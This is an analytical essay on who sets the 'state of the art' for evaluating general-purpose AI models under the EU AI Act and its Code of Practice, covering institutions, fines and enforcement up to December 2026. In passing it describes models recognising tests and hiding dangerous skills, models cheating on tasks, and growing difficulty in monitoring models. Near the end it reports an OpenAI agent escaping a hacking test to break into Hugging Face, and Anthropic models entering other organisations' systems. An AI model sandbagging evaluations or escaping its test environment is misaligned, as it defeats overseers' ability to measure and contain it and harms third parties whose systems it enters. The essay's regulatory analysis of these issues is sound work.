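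The second way is through the Signatory Taskforce, which the Code's signatories set up and the AI Office chairs. The European Commission says the Taskforce is meant to make companies apply the Code coherently. The Taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

The AI Office published its account of that meeting 17 days later. According to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), the Office said that an analysis of how people actually use a model can form part of monitoring after release and feed into the risk assessment. It also said that companies may use "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and must meet strict requirements of proof and procedure. Under these clauses, a company reserves the right to relax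 its safeguards because competitors' models already pose a similar danger.

The Taskforce can therefore settle a question of interpretation within weeks. But it brings together only the AI Office and the companies that the Office supervises. An outside laboratory with evidence against a popular test cannot take part, and neither can Meta, which has not signed the Code.

The third way is to revise the Code. The experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. Their statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also asks the AI Office to give continuous guidance between reviews. Two years is quick for legislation, but several generations of models can appear in that time.

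A revised Code might also apply to companies that never signed it. Article 56 lets the Commission give a code "general validity" in the EU but doesn't define the phrase. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* compares this with German labour law, under which the state can extend a collective agreement to every employer in an industry. On that reading, the Commission could apply the Code's definition of the state of the art to Meta, which didn't sign it. The article considers a narrower reading defensible too.

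Finally, the AI Office can shape the standard by enforcing it. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and reports that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates them to 29 August and lists independent external evaluations among their subjects. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92.

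### Whether the AI Office can do the work

A legal right to test a model does not guarantee early access. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported one such delay in September. Three months is a long time to wait when the purpose is to check whether tests from a few months earlier still work.

Staffing also limits the AI Office. The drafting chairs praised its technical employees but said there were too few of them. They wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also complained that urgent deadlines left nobody assigned to follow developments at the frontier, and proposed a unit to do so.

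The Office has since improved on this. Mätzler reports that it appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Office presented the Act's Advisory Forum with a review of technological developments, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The review is close to what the chairs wanted, but one presentation does not show that the Office can judge a disputed evaluation method.

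The civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain still doubt that the EU can check what companies tell it. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, they argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results.

The AI Office does not depend on providers for money, but it is part of the European Commission, which also wants Europe to build and use more AI. At the AI Board's November meeting, for example, the Commission reported on expanding European AI products for small companies. An official under pressure to help a European developer might hesitate to declare an expensive test state of the art.

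### The Scientific Panel and the Joint Research Centre

The Scientific Panel, which has 60 members according to Arab48, is less exposed to that pressure. The AI Act requires the panel's members to be independent of AI providers. Their tasks include helping to develop tools and methods for evaluating general-purpose models, and they can alert the AI Office to a possible systemic risk.

The Panel advises the AI Office but does not make decisions. Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, signatories must take account of relevant information from the Panel when they compile their list of possible risks, but Measure 3.2 does not require them to use a method that the Panel recommends.

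The Panel is also at an early stage. Uuk reports that its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, talked with the AI Board and the Advisory Forum in November about how the three bodies could work together. Virkkunen has spoken of using the Panel's recommendations. It is unclear how fast the experts can agree on a disputed method, or whether they will get confidential test results in time to study them.

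The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has a longer record. It runs the Seville office, so it has experience turning evidence from opposing interests into a reference text.

The Joint Research Centre has begun similar work on AI. It coordinated a pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025 and released six external studies in October 2025. One examines the role of safety benchmarks in evaluating systemic risk, and others deal with training compute and high-impact capabilities. The work informed the Commission's guidelines on which providers have duties under the AI Act.

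Deciding which models the law covers is a different task from deciding which tests are good enough. The studies also took about 13 months from the start of the expert pool to publication. The Centre could run a longer inquiry, such as one into how to validate tests for biological risk, but it would struggle to warn providers within weeks that a benchmark had stopped working.

### Government institutes and their network

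Governments outside the EU have built some of the strongest testing teams. The drafting chairs cited the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as a model for recruitment, because it pays well above normal government salaries, hires quickly and has attracted people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AISI has no regulation to enforce, so it needs developers' agreement to access their models.

AISI belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. The network's ten members include the EU, France, Japan and the United States. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first best-practice guidance from the network, which completed it around a meeting in Seoul in July.

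The guidance explains to independent evaluators how to define an evaluation's goal, choose benchmarks that fit it, keep results comparable, bring out a model's abilities, and record and debug the tests. It builds on AI 800-2, a guidance document from the US standards institute NIST.

These instructions would help decide a dispute about careless work. If a provider gave its own model ten attempts at each problem and an older model only one, an expert could cite the guidance on comparability to criticise the comparison. The instructions help less with the hardest current problems in evaluation, which concern long tasks and models that cheat. The network plans to work on the abilities of AI agents next.

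Some members have published on other difficulties. The French institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. It then recommends starting with light tests and going deeper only if these find something. This sequence resembles the Code's stepwise approach.

EU law gives the network no power to set the state of the art, but the network's work can become part of it through the EU's membership. The Code also requires signatories to consider information from certain initiatives when they identify risks, including the network if the AI Office has endorsed it for this purpose. RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* suggests that US policymakers could empower NIST to harmonise testing practices and evaluation standards with the AI Office and other bodies.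 A shared standard would spare companies duplicate tests, but governments would have to agree on it, and some want to protect their own AI companies.

### Independent evaluators

Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, can work faster than an international network, and they develop many of the evaluation methods. Under the Code, one sign that someone is qualified to evaluate a model is that they have designed a published method that is peer-reviewed or widely used.

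The Code requires signatories to involve these organisations in testing but gives the organisations no authority over the standard. Signatories must arrange outside tests before release. After release, they must give enough evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the available chains of thought. An evaluator that follows the agreed disclosure rules may publish its findings, and the signatory can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

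These rules should reduce a problem METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI could block conclusions that relied on confidential information. But the publication rule in Measure 3.5 covers testing after release, when it is too late to change the release decision.

An evaluator counts as independent under the Code if it does not depend on the provider financially, operationally or for its management. That could be hard to judge for a small organisation that earns most of its income from three AI companies. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of an AI Office workshop on qualifications and independence.

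An evaluator can also have an interest in seeing its own method recognized. METR, for example, would gain influence if its time horizon became an official part of the state of the art, even if it earned no money. Someone other than the evaluator should decide whether its method qualifies.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, has some of the broadest scientific backing of any document on AI. Its advisory panel has representatives from 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD.

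But they give only technical feedback. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise calls its discussion of risk management practices descriptive, and finds that evidence of how well they work in the real world is still limited.

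The AI Office could cite the report to prove that researchers know about a method or a weakness. For example, a provider could not easily claim in late 2026 that nobody had warned it that models can recognise tests. The report does not help decide which of two methods the law requires, and some of the governments on the panel might withdraw their support if it did.

The table compares the candidates.

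| Candidate | Legal mandate | Competence | Access | Independence from providers | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers together | None, but they determine best practice under the Code | High | Each has its own models and methods | None | Fast |
| European standards bodies | Strong, if the Commission requests a standard | Depends on the committee | What members choose to share | Partial | Slow |
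| AI Office | Strong | Growing, with a small staff | Legal powers, but delays in practice | Good, though it is open to political pressure | Weeks for Taskforce reports, perhaps two years for the Code |
| Scientific Panel | Advisory | High | Mainly through the AI Office | Required by law | Untested |
| Joint Research Centre | Advisory | High for organising research | Mainly through the Commission | Good | About a year for its first studies |
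| Government institutes | None in EU law | High | By agreement with providers | Good, but access depends on goodwill | Two years to the network's first guidance |
| Independent evaluators | None to set standards | High | On terms agreed with providers | Varies | Fast |
| International AI Safety Report | None | High | Mainly published research | Good | Yearly, with updates |

The AI Office is the only candidate whose view of the state of the art can already have legal consequences, but it needs knowledge from others to form that view. Providers, evaluators and government institutes hold most of that knowledge, but none of them can make a method count as state of the art under Article 55.

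### The proposal by Eder, Oueslati and colleagues

A memo from April 2026 sets out how these bodies could work together. Its 17 authors come from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, The Future Society and other organisations. They discussed an early version in October 2025 at a workshop with experts in AI and other high-risk fields.

The Code requires the state of the art to go beyond best practice. Eder and colleagues infer that acceptance by providers cannot be the test for it, so a wider group that includes academics, civil society and independent experts must judge. Anyone, including a provider, may advance the state of the art if their claim is robust, which peer review, independent reproduction or a structured survey of experts could show.

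The first half of this argument follows directly from the Code. The second half is a reasonable addition, since the glossary does not specify who decides what lies beyond best practice. Someone has to check that a provider's method is better than everyone else's, even if the provider argues that having such a method is enough to reach the forefront alone. Outside checking is the natural way to do this because the Code requires evaluations to be reproducible.

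The memo proposes three criteria for a method:

- **Availability** means that providers can feasibly adopt the method and that it is not merely an aspiration. Its owner does not always have to publish it in full.
- **Proportionality** means that the method should be at the "optimal frontier of effectiveness and burden".
- **Verifiability** means that people other than providers can examine the claims made for the method. Its developer must document it clearly and, where it rests on experiments, others must be able to reproduce the results.

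Availability is broader here than in Schmitz's account, since a method that nobody sells can still qualify if providers can build it themselves. Verifiability partly replaces the German requirement of practical suitability, because a method with reproducible results has at least worked for more than one evaluator.

### How a new test would become state of the art

The first of the three steps in the process is to identify a gap in current evaluation methods. For example, monitoring might show that new models often recognise tests and hide dangerous skills, and that current methods fail to detect this.

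In the second step, anyone may offer a solution. A university team might train 40 models to hide a skill and show that its new method finds the skill in 34 of them, while the usual method finds it in 12. The team would send the evidence to the AI Office and share it more widely if that is safe. A second laboratory might then repeat the experiment with models from another company and get a similar result.

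In the third step, the AI Office assesses the method against the criteria, with the Scientific Panel's help where necessary. If the method qualifies, the Office publicly announces that the state of the art has changed, so providers would not first learn of the change from an investigation of their last release.

Eder and colleagues make five recommendations to the AI Office to put this into practice:

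1. It should issue guidance on how to assess the state of the art, including how to measure whether a method is effective.
2. It should create secure channels through which people can submit and share evidence.
3. It should formalise the Scientific Panel's role, so that the Panel can give opinions on disputed or especially important claims.
4. It should regularly collect insights from leading researchers, government institutes and the Network of Evaluators.
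5. It should keep a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with different levels of access for sensitive details.

The register would be the most visible change. The Signatory Taskforce can tell its members what the AI Office expects, but a register would also reach researchers, outside evaluators and companies that have not signed the Code. It would resemble TeleTrusT's guideline on IT security, except that the regulator would publish it.

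It would need entries for methods that are no longer state of the art, such as SWE-bench Pro, as well as for new ones. An entry should also name the models on which somebody has shown the method to work.

### Whether burden belongs in the definition

Schmitz leaves cost out of the definition of the state of the art, while Eder and colleagues include burden in it. Including burden seems to give providers an argument not found in Article 55.

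How serious this is depends on what the "optimal frontier" means. Suppose three tests look for hidden dangerous skills in 100 models that researchers have prepared:

| Test | Hidden skills found | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | EUR 100,000 |
| B | 95 | EUR 1 million |
| C | 90 | EUR 500,000 |

Test C is not on the frontier, because test A finds just as many skills for a fifth of the price. Excluding C does not reduce safety, so even Schmitz would have little reason to object. A and B are both on the frontier, since one is cheaper and the other finds more skills, and the criterion alone does not determine which of them a provider must use.

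Eder and colleagues describe proportionality as balancing effectiveness against burden, so a provider could argue that five more skills are not worth EUR 900,000. But they also hold that where a risk is uncertain or elevated, the precautionary principle justifies more demanding measures even at greater cost. A model that might help someone spread a disease would therefore need test B.

They also say their criteria reflect precedent in EU law, and there is some. The definition of best available techniques takes costs into account, but for the whole industry rather than for each plant. If the AI Office assessed burden the same way, the state of the art would still be the same for every provider. If it looked at each company's budget, a poor company would have an easier standard than a rich one for an equally dangerous model.

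The objection is therefore strongest when cost is assessed individually. The AI Office could avoid it by listing B as the state of the art and, as the Code does, applying proportionality afterwards, when deciding how much testing a particular model needs. A provider with a weak model could then justify using A without making A the standard for everyone.

### One office as author and enforcer

Under the proposal, the AI Office would both decide what the state of the art is and investigate companies for failing to meet it. It might list a method because a company it already suspects does not use that method, or leave out a good method because its own staff could not check the results. Emissions law divides these jobs between the Commission and the national authorities that issue permits.

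The proposal limits the danger by letting anyone submit evidence and by giving the Scientific Panel a role in disputed cases. But the Panel would only support the assessment, and the AI Office would make the final decision. The proposal would offer stronger protection if the Panel published its opinion before the Office decided, and if the Office had to give reasons for departing from it. A new entry should also have a start date, so that the Office could not use it against an evaluation that a provider had already finished.

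The AI Office would hold both roles even without a register, because it already has to interpret Article 55 whenever it examines a provider's evaluation. It would do so case by case, mostly in confidence and after the provider had chosen how to evaluate its model. A company worried about an arbitrary regulator should prefer a published register, as long as courts can review the decisions based on it.

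### Methods that nobody outside may see

A test that works only while it is secret is difficult to verify. If the questions in a test for biological weapons knowledge became public, for example, they might help an attacker. Eder and colleagues reply that partial disclosure can be enough where sharing a method would create a security risk or make the method less effective. They therefore want secure channels and different levels of access to the register.

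The Canadian member of the international network takes a similar position in an essay that AISI summarises as a case for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and method, combined with "selective disclosure" of dangerous material such as cyber datasets. The Code also accepts the secure release of test data, software and documentation to the AI Office as a way to show that results are reproducible.

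This works well if only the questions are secret, because the AI Office can inspect them and competitors can still read how the test works.

Partial disclosure works less well if the technique itself is secret. If the register reveals only that the technique exists, the technique fails the availability criterion for everyone but its owner. The AI Office could show others the details under a duty of confidentiality, but the owner would then lose its advantage and might not submit its next idea.

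Outside checking is also weaker when few people can take part. A method that 200 researchers have tried to break is more trustworthy than one that three officials have examined in private. The AI Office could still use the secret method's results as evidence about its owner's model, but it should be slower to make the method a standard for other developers.

### The case for leaving it to providers

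Some would prefer no official list of tests. Providers see new models first and know how they fail, so they can fix a flawed test sooner than officials can. A list might also narrow providers' attention. If the AI Office lists seven tests, a cautious compliance department will pay for those seven and may refuse to pay for an eighth, even if the engineers think the eighth matters most.

*The AI Act's GPAI Code* argues more generally for shared regulation. Where technology changes quickly, companies can take account of a particular product's context and create legal certainty for themselves by writing private standards. Many leading AI companies already exceed the legal minimum, for example through voluntary outside audits. The article warns that they would have less reason to do so if regulators enforced every voluntary improvement as a duty.

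The small number of companies makes cooperation easier. The Code's drafting chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, so a few experts from each could meet in one room. But so few companies could also easily agree on a standard that suits them, with no customers or members of the public there to object.

The Code's wording supports a stronger reply to the argument that providers alone should determine the state of the art. If their agreement were enough, the words "goes beyond best practice" would have no effect. Providers can supply much of the evidence, as the proposal by Eder and colleagues allows, but a signatory to the Code can hardly argue that they should be the only judges.

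### The case for standards bodies

The objection about the AI Office's double role applies less to standards bodies. A committee would write the standard, the Commission would decide whether to accept it, and the AI Office would enforce it. Providers could take part without controlling the result, and those that followed the standard would receive a presumption of conformity, which a register entry cannot give them.

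A standard also lasts long enough for companies to plan around it. A provider that builds a laboratory for trials with people wants to know that such trials will still be accepted in three years. If it had to follow a register that changes every few months, the provider might spend more time switching methods than learning to use any of them well.

Standards committees need consensus, and evaluation methods can fail before a committee reaches it. Standards could sensibly cover the more stable parts of the work. Engineers could agree on how to record each attempt, how to report uncertainty, and how to show results both with and without the attempts in which a model cheated. Those rules would have been useful for the models of 2025 and will probably still be useful for those of 2028. The choice of tests changes too quickly for committees, so the AI Office would still need another way to keep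 it current.

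## Whether a provider can be fined under a standard nobody has written down

No register or harmonised standard yet lists the evaluations that count as state of the art, but the Commission has been able to fine providers for weak evaluations since August 2026. A provider facing such a fine could object in four steps:

1. A penalty is lawful only if the company could foresee that the law forbade its conduct.
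2. Nobody has fixed what the state of the art in AI evaluation is.
3. A provider therefore cannot foresee which evaluations fall short of it.
4. A fine for falling short is therefore unlawful.

The objection has some academic support. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act's concept of systemic risk creates more uncertainty than it resolves, leaves important decisions to the companies and undermines the Act's aim of legal certainty. Carey still considers regulation essential, and his subject is which risks the Act covers, not how to test for them. But if the scope of the risks is unclear, a provider doesn't know exactly what to test for or how good the tests must be.

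### How much warning a company can expect

The first step is sound in principle, but it leaves open how precise the warning must be. The Court of Justice addressed this question in *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P, 2005), which concerned a cartel of district-heating pipe makers. The Commission had calculated their fines under guidelines adopted only after the cartel had ended, and the companies complained that they could not have expected this.

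The court rejected the complaint. It held that foreseeability depends on the text of a rule, the field it covers, and the number and status of the people who must follow it. A rule can be foreseeable even if a company needs legal advice to understand it, and the court expects professionals to take special care in assessing the risks of their business.

That reasoning applies well to the companies that develop frontier models, because there are few of them, they employ lawyers and evaluation specialists, and they can ask the AI Office what it expects. But the pipe makers must have known that cartels were illegal, and this part of their case concerned the size of the fines. An AI provider would be disputing whether it had broken the law, and a court might require a clearer warning before finding that it had.

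The Kalkar ruling, which accepted open-ended terms in nuclear law, helps the Commission only a little, because it concerned the conditions for a licence rather than a penalty. The Irish fine against Meta is a closer precedent, since the GDPR's security duty is just as open-ended. But Meta's was a clear-cut case, because it had stored passwords in plain text.

### Evaluations that fall short on any reading

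The second step is true if it means that nobody has listed every sufficient evaluation, but that doesn't put every evaluation in doubt. A driver doing 150 kilometres per hour in fog knows he is breaking a law that requires a "reasonable" speed, even if the law gives no figure.

Suppose three providers have models that might help with cyberattacks. The first gives its model 300 multiple-choice questions and does no adversarial testing. It breaches Article 55 on any reading, because the article expressly requires adversarial testing.

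The second provider does some adversarial testing but relies mainly on a benchmark, even though its own engineers have found that the benchmark's answers were in the training data. A method that the provider knows to be broken does not meet any grade of technical standard.

The third provider builds a good practice network and hires two outside teams to attack it with the model. Its evaluation leaves out a method that a university published five weeks before testing ended and that a second laboratory has just reproduced. Specialists could reasonably disagree about whether the evaluation reflects the state of the art.

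The third step of the objection therefore holds for the third provider but not the other two. A standard can be too vague to justify a fine in a close case but clear enough to justify one in an obvious case.

The fourth step leaves out the requirement of fault. Even if the third provider chose the wrong method, the Commission may be unable to show the intent or negligence that Article 101 requires if the provider compared the available methods carefully and had good reasons for its choice.

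The objection also applies to only one of the four grounds for a fine. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request for information or answers it incorrectly. Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)* gives the other two grounds, which are failing to carry out a measure the Commission requested and refusing access to a model it wants to evaluate. For example, a provider can understand a letter demanding access by 1 June without knowing the state of the art.

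### A dispute begins with a letter

The third provider's case shows how the Commission might deal with real doubt. Suppose the provider has not signed the Code. It finishes testing its model on 10 February 2027 and releases it on 1 March. In the tests, the model completes 3 of the 20 steps in a practice attack. The university's method, published in early January, gives a model better tools and lets it learn from failed attempts. On 20 April another team publishes an even stronger method.

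In June the AI Office sends a request for information. It may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. At this stage the Office only has to show that it needs the information to assess compliance, not prove a breach. Lawyers may reply for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for any errors.

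The provider has to do most of the explaining, because a company outside the Code must show that its own way of complying is adequate. The best evidence would be the test protocol, the records of each attempt and a memo from February explaining why the team left out the January method. A memo written in June, after the letter arrived, would be much less convincing.

This duty to demonstrate compliance is separate from the burden of proof for a fine. Article 101 allows a fine only when the Commission *finds* an infringement and fault, which suggests that the Commission must prove both. The two rules can fit together. The Commission may treat a provider's failure to produce records as evidence against the provider, but it has to refute a plausible justification if the provider gives one.

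In C-340/21, the Bulgarian data breach case, the Court of Justice put the burden of proof on the tax authority that held the data. The claimant was an individual seeking compensation, and she had no way to inspect the authority's servers. The Commission has less need for the provider to bear that burden, because it can demand documents and test the model itself. A penalty also requires stricter proof than compensation does.

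### The Commission's own evaluation

If the answers are insufficient to assess compliance, the AI Office may evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. RGPD's *Article 92* gives a second ground for evaluation, which is to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts, including members of the Panel, to carry out the evaluation. According to Blue Note Logic's *Article 92*, the Commission can request access through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or other technical means, including source code, and must give reasons and a deadline.

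Suppose the experts run the same practice attack in September with three methods:

| Method | Steps completed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The provider's method of February | 3 |
| The university's method of January | 12 |
| The newer method of April | 17 |

The model can complete 17 steps, which is a public safety concern, but the provider could not have used the April method in February. Only the rise from 3 to 12 steps is evidence against the original evaluation, because the January method was already public. If the experts had run only the April method, they would have learned how dangerous the model is but not whether the provider had broken the law.

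Article 55 doesn't set a date for judging the state of the art. For the February evaluation, the fairest date is when the provider finished testing or, at the latest, released the model. A later date would penalize the provider for not knowing something that nobody knew at the time. The provider could also argue that five weeks were too short to adopt the January method, because Article 55 only requires the provider's protocols to "reflect" the state of the art.

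If Article 55 requires the provider to keep its evaluation current while the model is on the market, the Commission could also ask why it had not tested again between April and September. That would be a separate alleged breach, with its own date and its own period for the provider to react. A decision that merged the two breaches would make it hard for a court to check what the provider should have known and when.

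### From requested measures to a fine

Before or instead of imposing a fine, the Commission can require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. In the example, it might ask the provider to block the functions that help the model break into computers.

The Commission should give the April method full weight in this decision, because the purpose is to prevent a future attack and that calls for the best knowledge it has in September. It would have to show why the danger justifies the measure, and the 17 completed steps would be strong evidence. The provider could use its own tests to argue that its other safeguards stop ordinary users from getting that far.

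A specific request also removes much of the uncertainty behind the objection. Once the Commission has told the provider to block certain functions by a certain date, a fine for ignoring the request doesn't depend on what the state of the art was. The provider can still argue in court that the request itself was unlawful.

A fine for the February evaluation is harder to justify. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. It would have to prove that the January method was available and worked, that a state-of-the-art evaluation required it, and that the provider was at least negligent in leaving it out. The Commission's case would be stronger if an engineer had warned by email in January that the chosen test was too weak, and weaker if an outside evaluator had advised the provider in writing that the new method was still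 unreliable.

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* also requires the Commission to take into account commitments that the provider made under Article 93(3) or in a code of practice. A provider that had promised in July to block the dangerous functions could therefore argue for a lower fine. The final amount must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* adds that fines should be subject to limitation periods, so the Commission would have only a limited time to fine a company over an evaluation.

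### What the judges would review

The EU courts can review all the Commission's decisions under the AI Act. The provider would normally bring its case to the General Court and could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

EU judges traditionally give the Commission some discretion in complex technical and economic assessments. They check whether it followed the procedure, gave reasons, got the facts right and avoided manifest errors. In the merger case *Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P, 2005), the Court of Justice held that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant and whether it can support the Commission's conclusion.

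On that approach, the judges probably wouldn't choose between two defensible ways of testing a model. They could annul the decision if the Commission had relied on the 17 steps without explaining that a method from April produced them, or if it had ignored a laboratory that tried the January method and failed to reproduce its results.

This protects the provider significantly, but it doesn't settle what the state of the art is. If the Commission's choice of method is reasonable and well documented, the court may uphold it even if another expert body would have chosen a different one. The AI Office would then have considerable influence over what the standard requires, and its first well-reasoned decision would matter to every other provider.

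The judges have more freedom over the fine. Article 101 gives them "unlimited jurisdiction", which means they may cancel, reduce or increase it, according to the European Commission's text. They don't have to find a manifest error first. Suppose the provider has a turnover of EUR 4 billion, so the ceiling is EUR 120 million, and the Commission fines it EUR 40 million. A court that accepted the breach could still cut the fine to EUR 10 million because the January method was so new. It could also raise the fine to EUR 60 million, so a provider that sues risks paying more.

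That power applies only to penalties. If the provider challenged an order to withdraw its model, the judges could annul the order or uphold it, but they could not replace it with a milder one. Legal uncertainty may therefore save a provider money even if it still has to withdraw its model.

### Providers inside and outside the Code

A provider that had signed the Code could rely on it when answering the AI Office's letter. If it had followed the relevant measures and kept the required records, the Commission, which approved the Code, would find it hard to call the provider negligent.

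The Code would also make some breaches easier to prove. Under its definition of the state of the art, a signatory could not defend the February test by showing that its competitors used the same one. The Code also requires testers to match the skill of likely attackers, so if ordinary criminals could have used the January method, leaving it out would count heavily against the signatory.

Breaking the GPAI Code is not among the grounds for a fine in Article 101, although *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, written when the Code was still a draft, suggests that signatories may face extra financial penalties for breaking their commitments. The paper also mentions companies that refuse to sign because they expect regulators to pursue signatories first. To fine a signatory that broke the Code, the Commission would still have to show that the company had infringed the Act, ignored a requested measure or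 obstructed the investigation. The broken commitment could serve as evidence and affect the amount of the fine.

A company that hasn't signed the Code can design a different evaluation without explaining each departure from the Code's measures, but it has no approved text to point to if the AI Office finds that evaluation inadequate. Its complaint that nobody told it what to do is somewhat weaker, because it could have used the Code as a guide. The Code is voluntary, though, so refusing to sign cannot itself be negligence.

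### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq, one set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined the AI Office's informal talks.

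Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which makes it unclear whether they were binding. Mondaq explains that, for certain AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request but risks a fine if it answers and misleads the Office. Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, does not treat simple requests separately and requires the provider to supply the information. The requests were therefore probably binding despite their title. *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, in Diário de Notícias, reports that all the main AI companies answered the questions about safety, so none of them tested whether they had to.

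The Commission then took a firmer tone because of incidents during the summer. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that in July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test of its hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic later reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had entered other organisations' systems in three cases.

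On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission was still working on its own secure test environments.

In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026).

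Lawyers doubt that the Act applies to these incidents, because it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official's reply that the Act does apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. Article 55(1)(b) partly supports the official's view, because it requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development". But the separate clause on evaluations does not mention development, and no court has decided how far the exemption goes. The exemption would not have helped the provider in the example, because it had put its model on the market.

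On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which of them affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed afterwards. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Uuk notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That question bears directly on whether older evaluation methods still work.

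In mid-October, Hardwareluxx reported that the Commission had not found an infringement or imposed a sanction. The November reports describe more questions, but no evaluation under Article 92, no requested measure and no fine. Virkkunen said that information requests always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations. In their open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urge the Commission to go further if necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

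The Commission has not yet had to prove in a decision that an evaluation fell below the state of the art. But Virkkunen told reporters that the AI Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Article 55 doesn't mention outside experts, though the Code normally requires them. If the Commission applies this requirement to a company that never signed the Code, it will have to argue that a state-of-the-art evaluation includes outside testing. The company could reply that it had no fair warning, and it would have a stronger objection than a provider that had done no adversarial testing.
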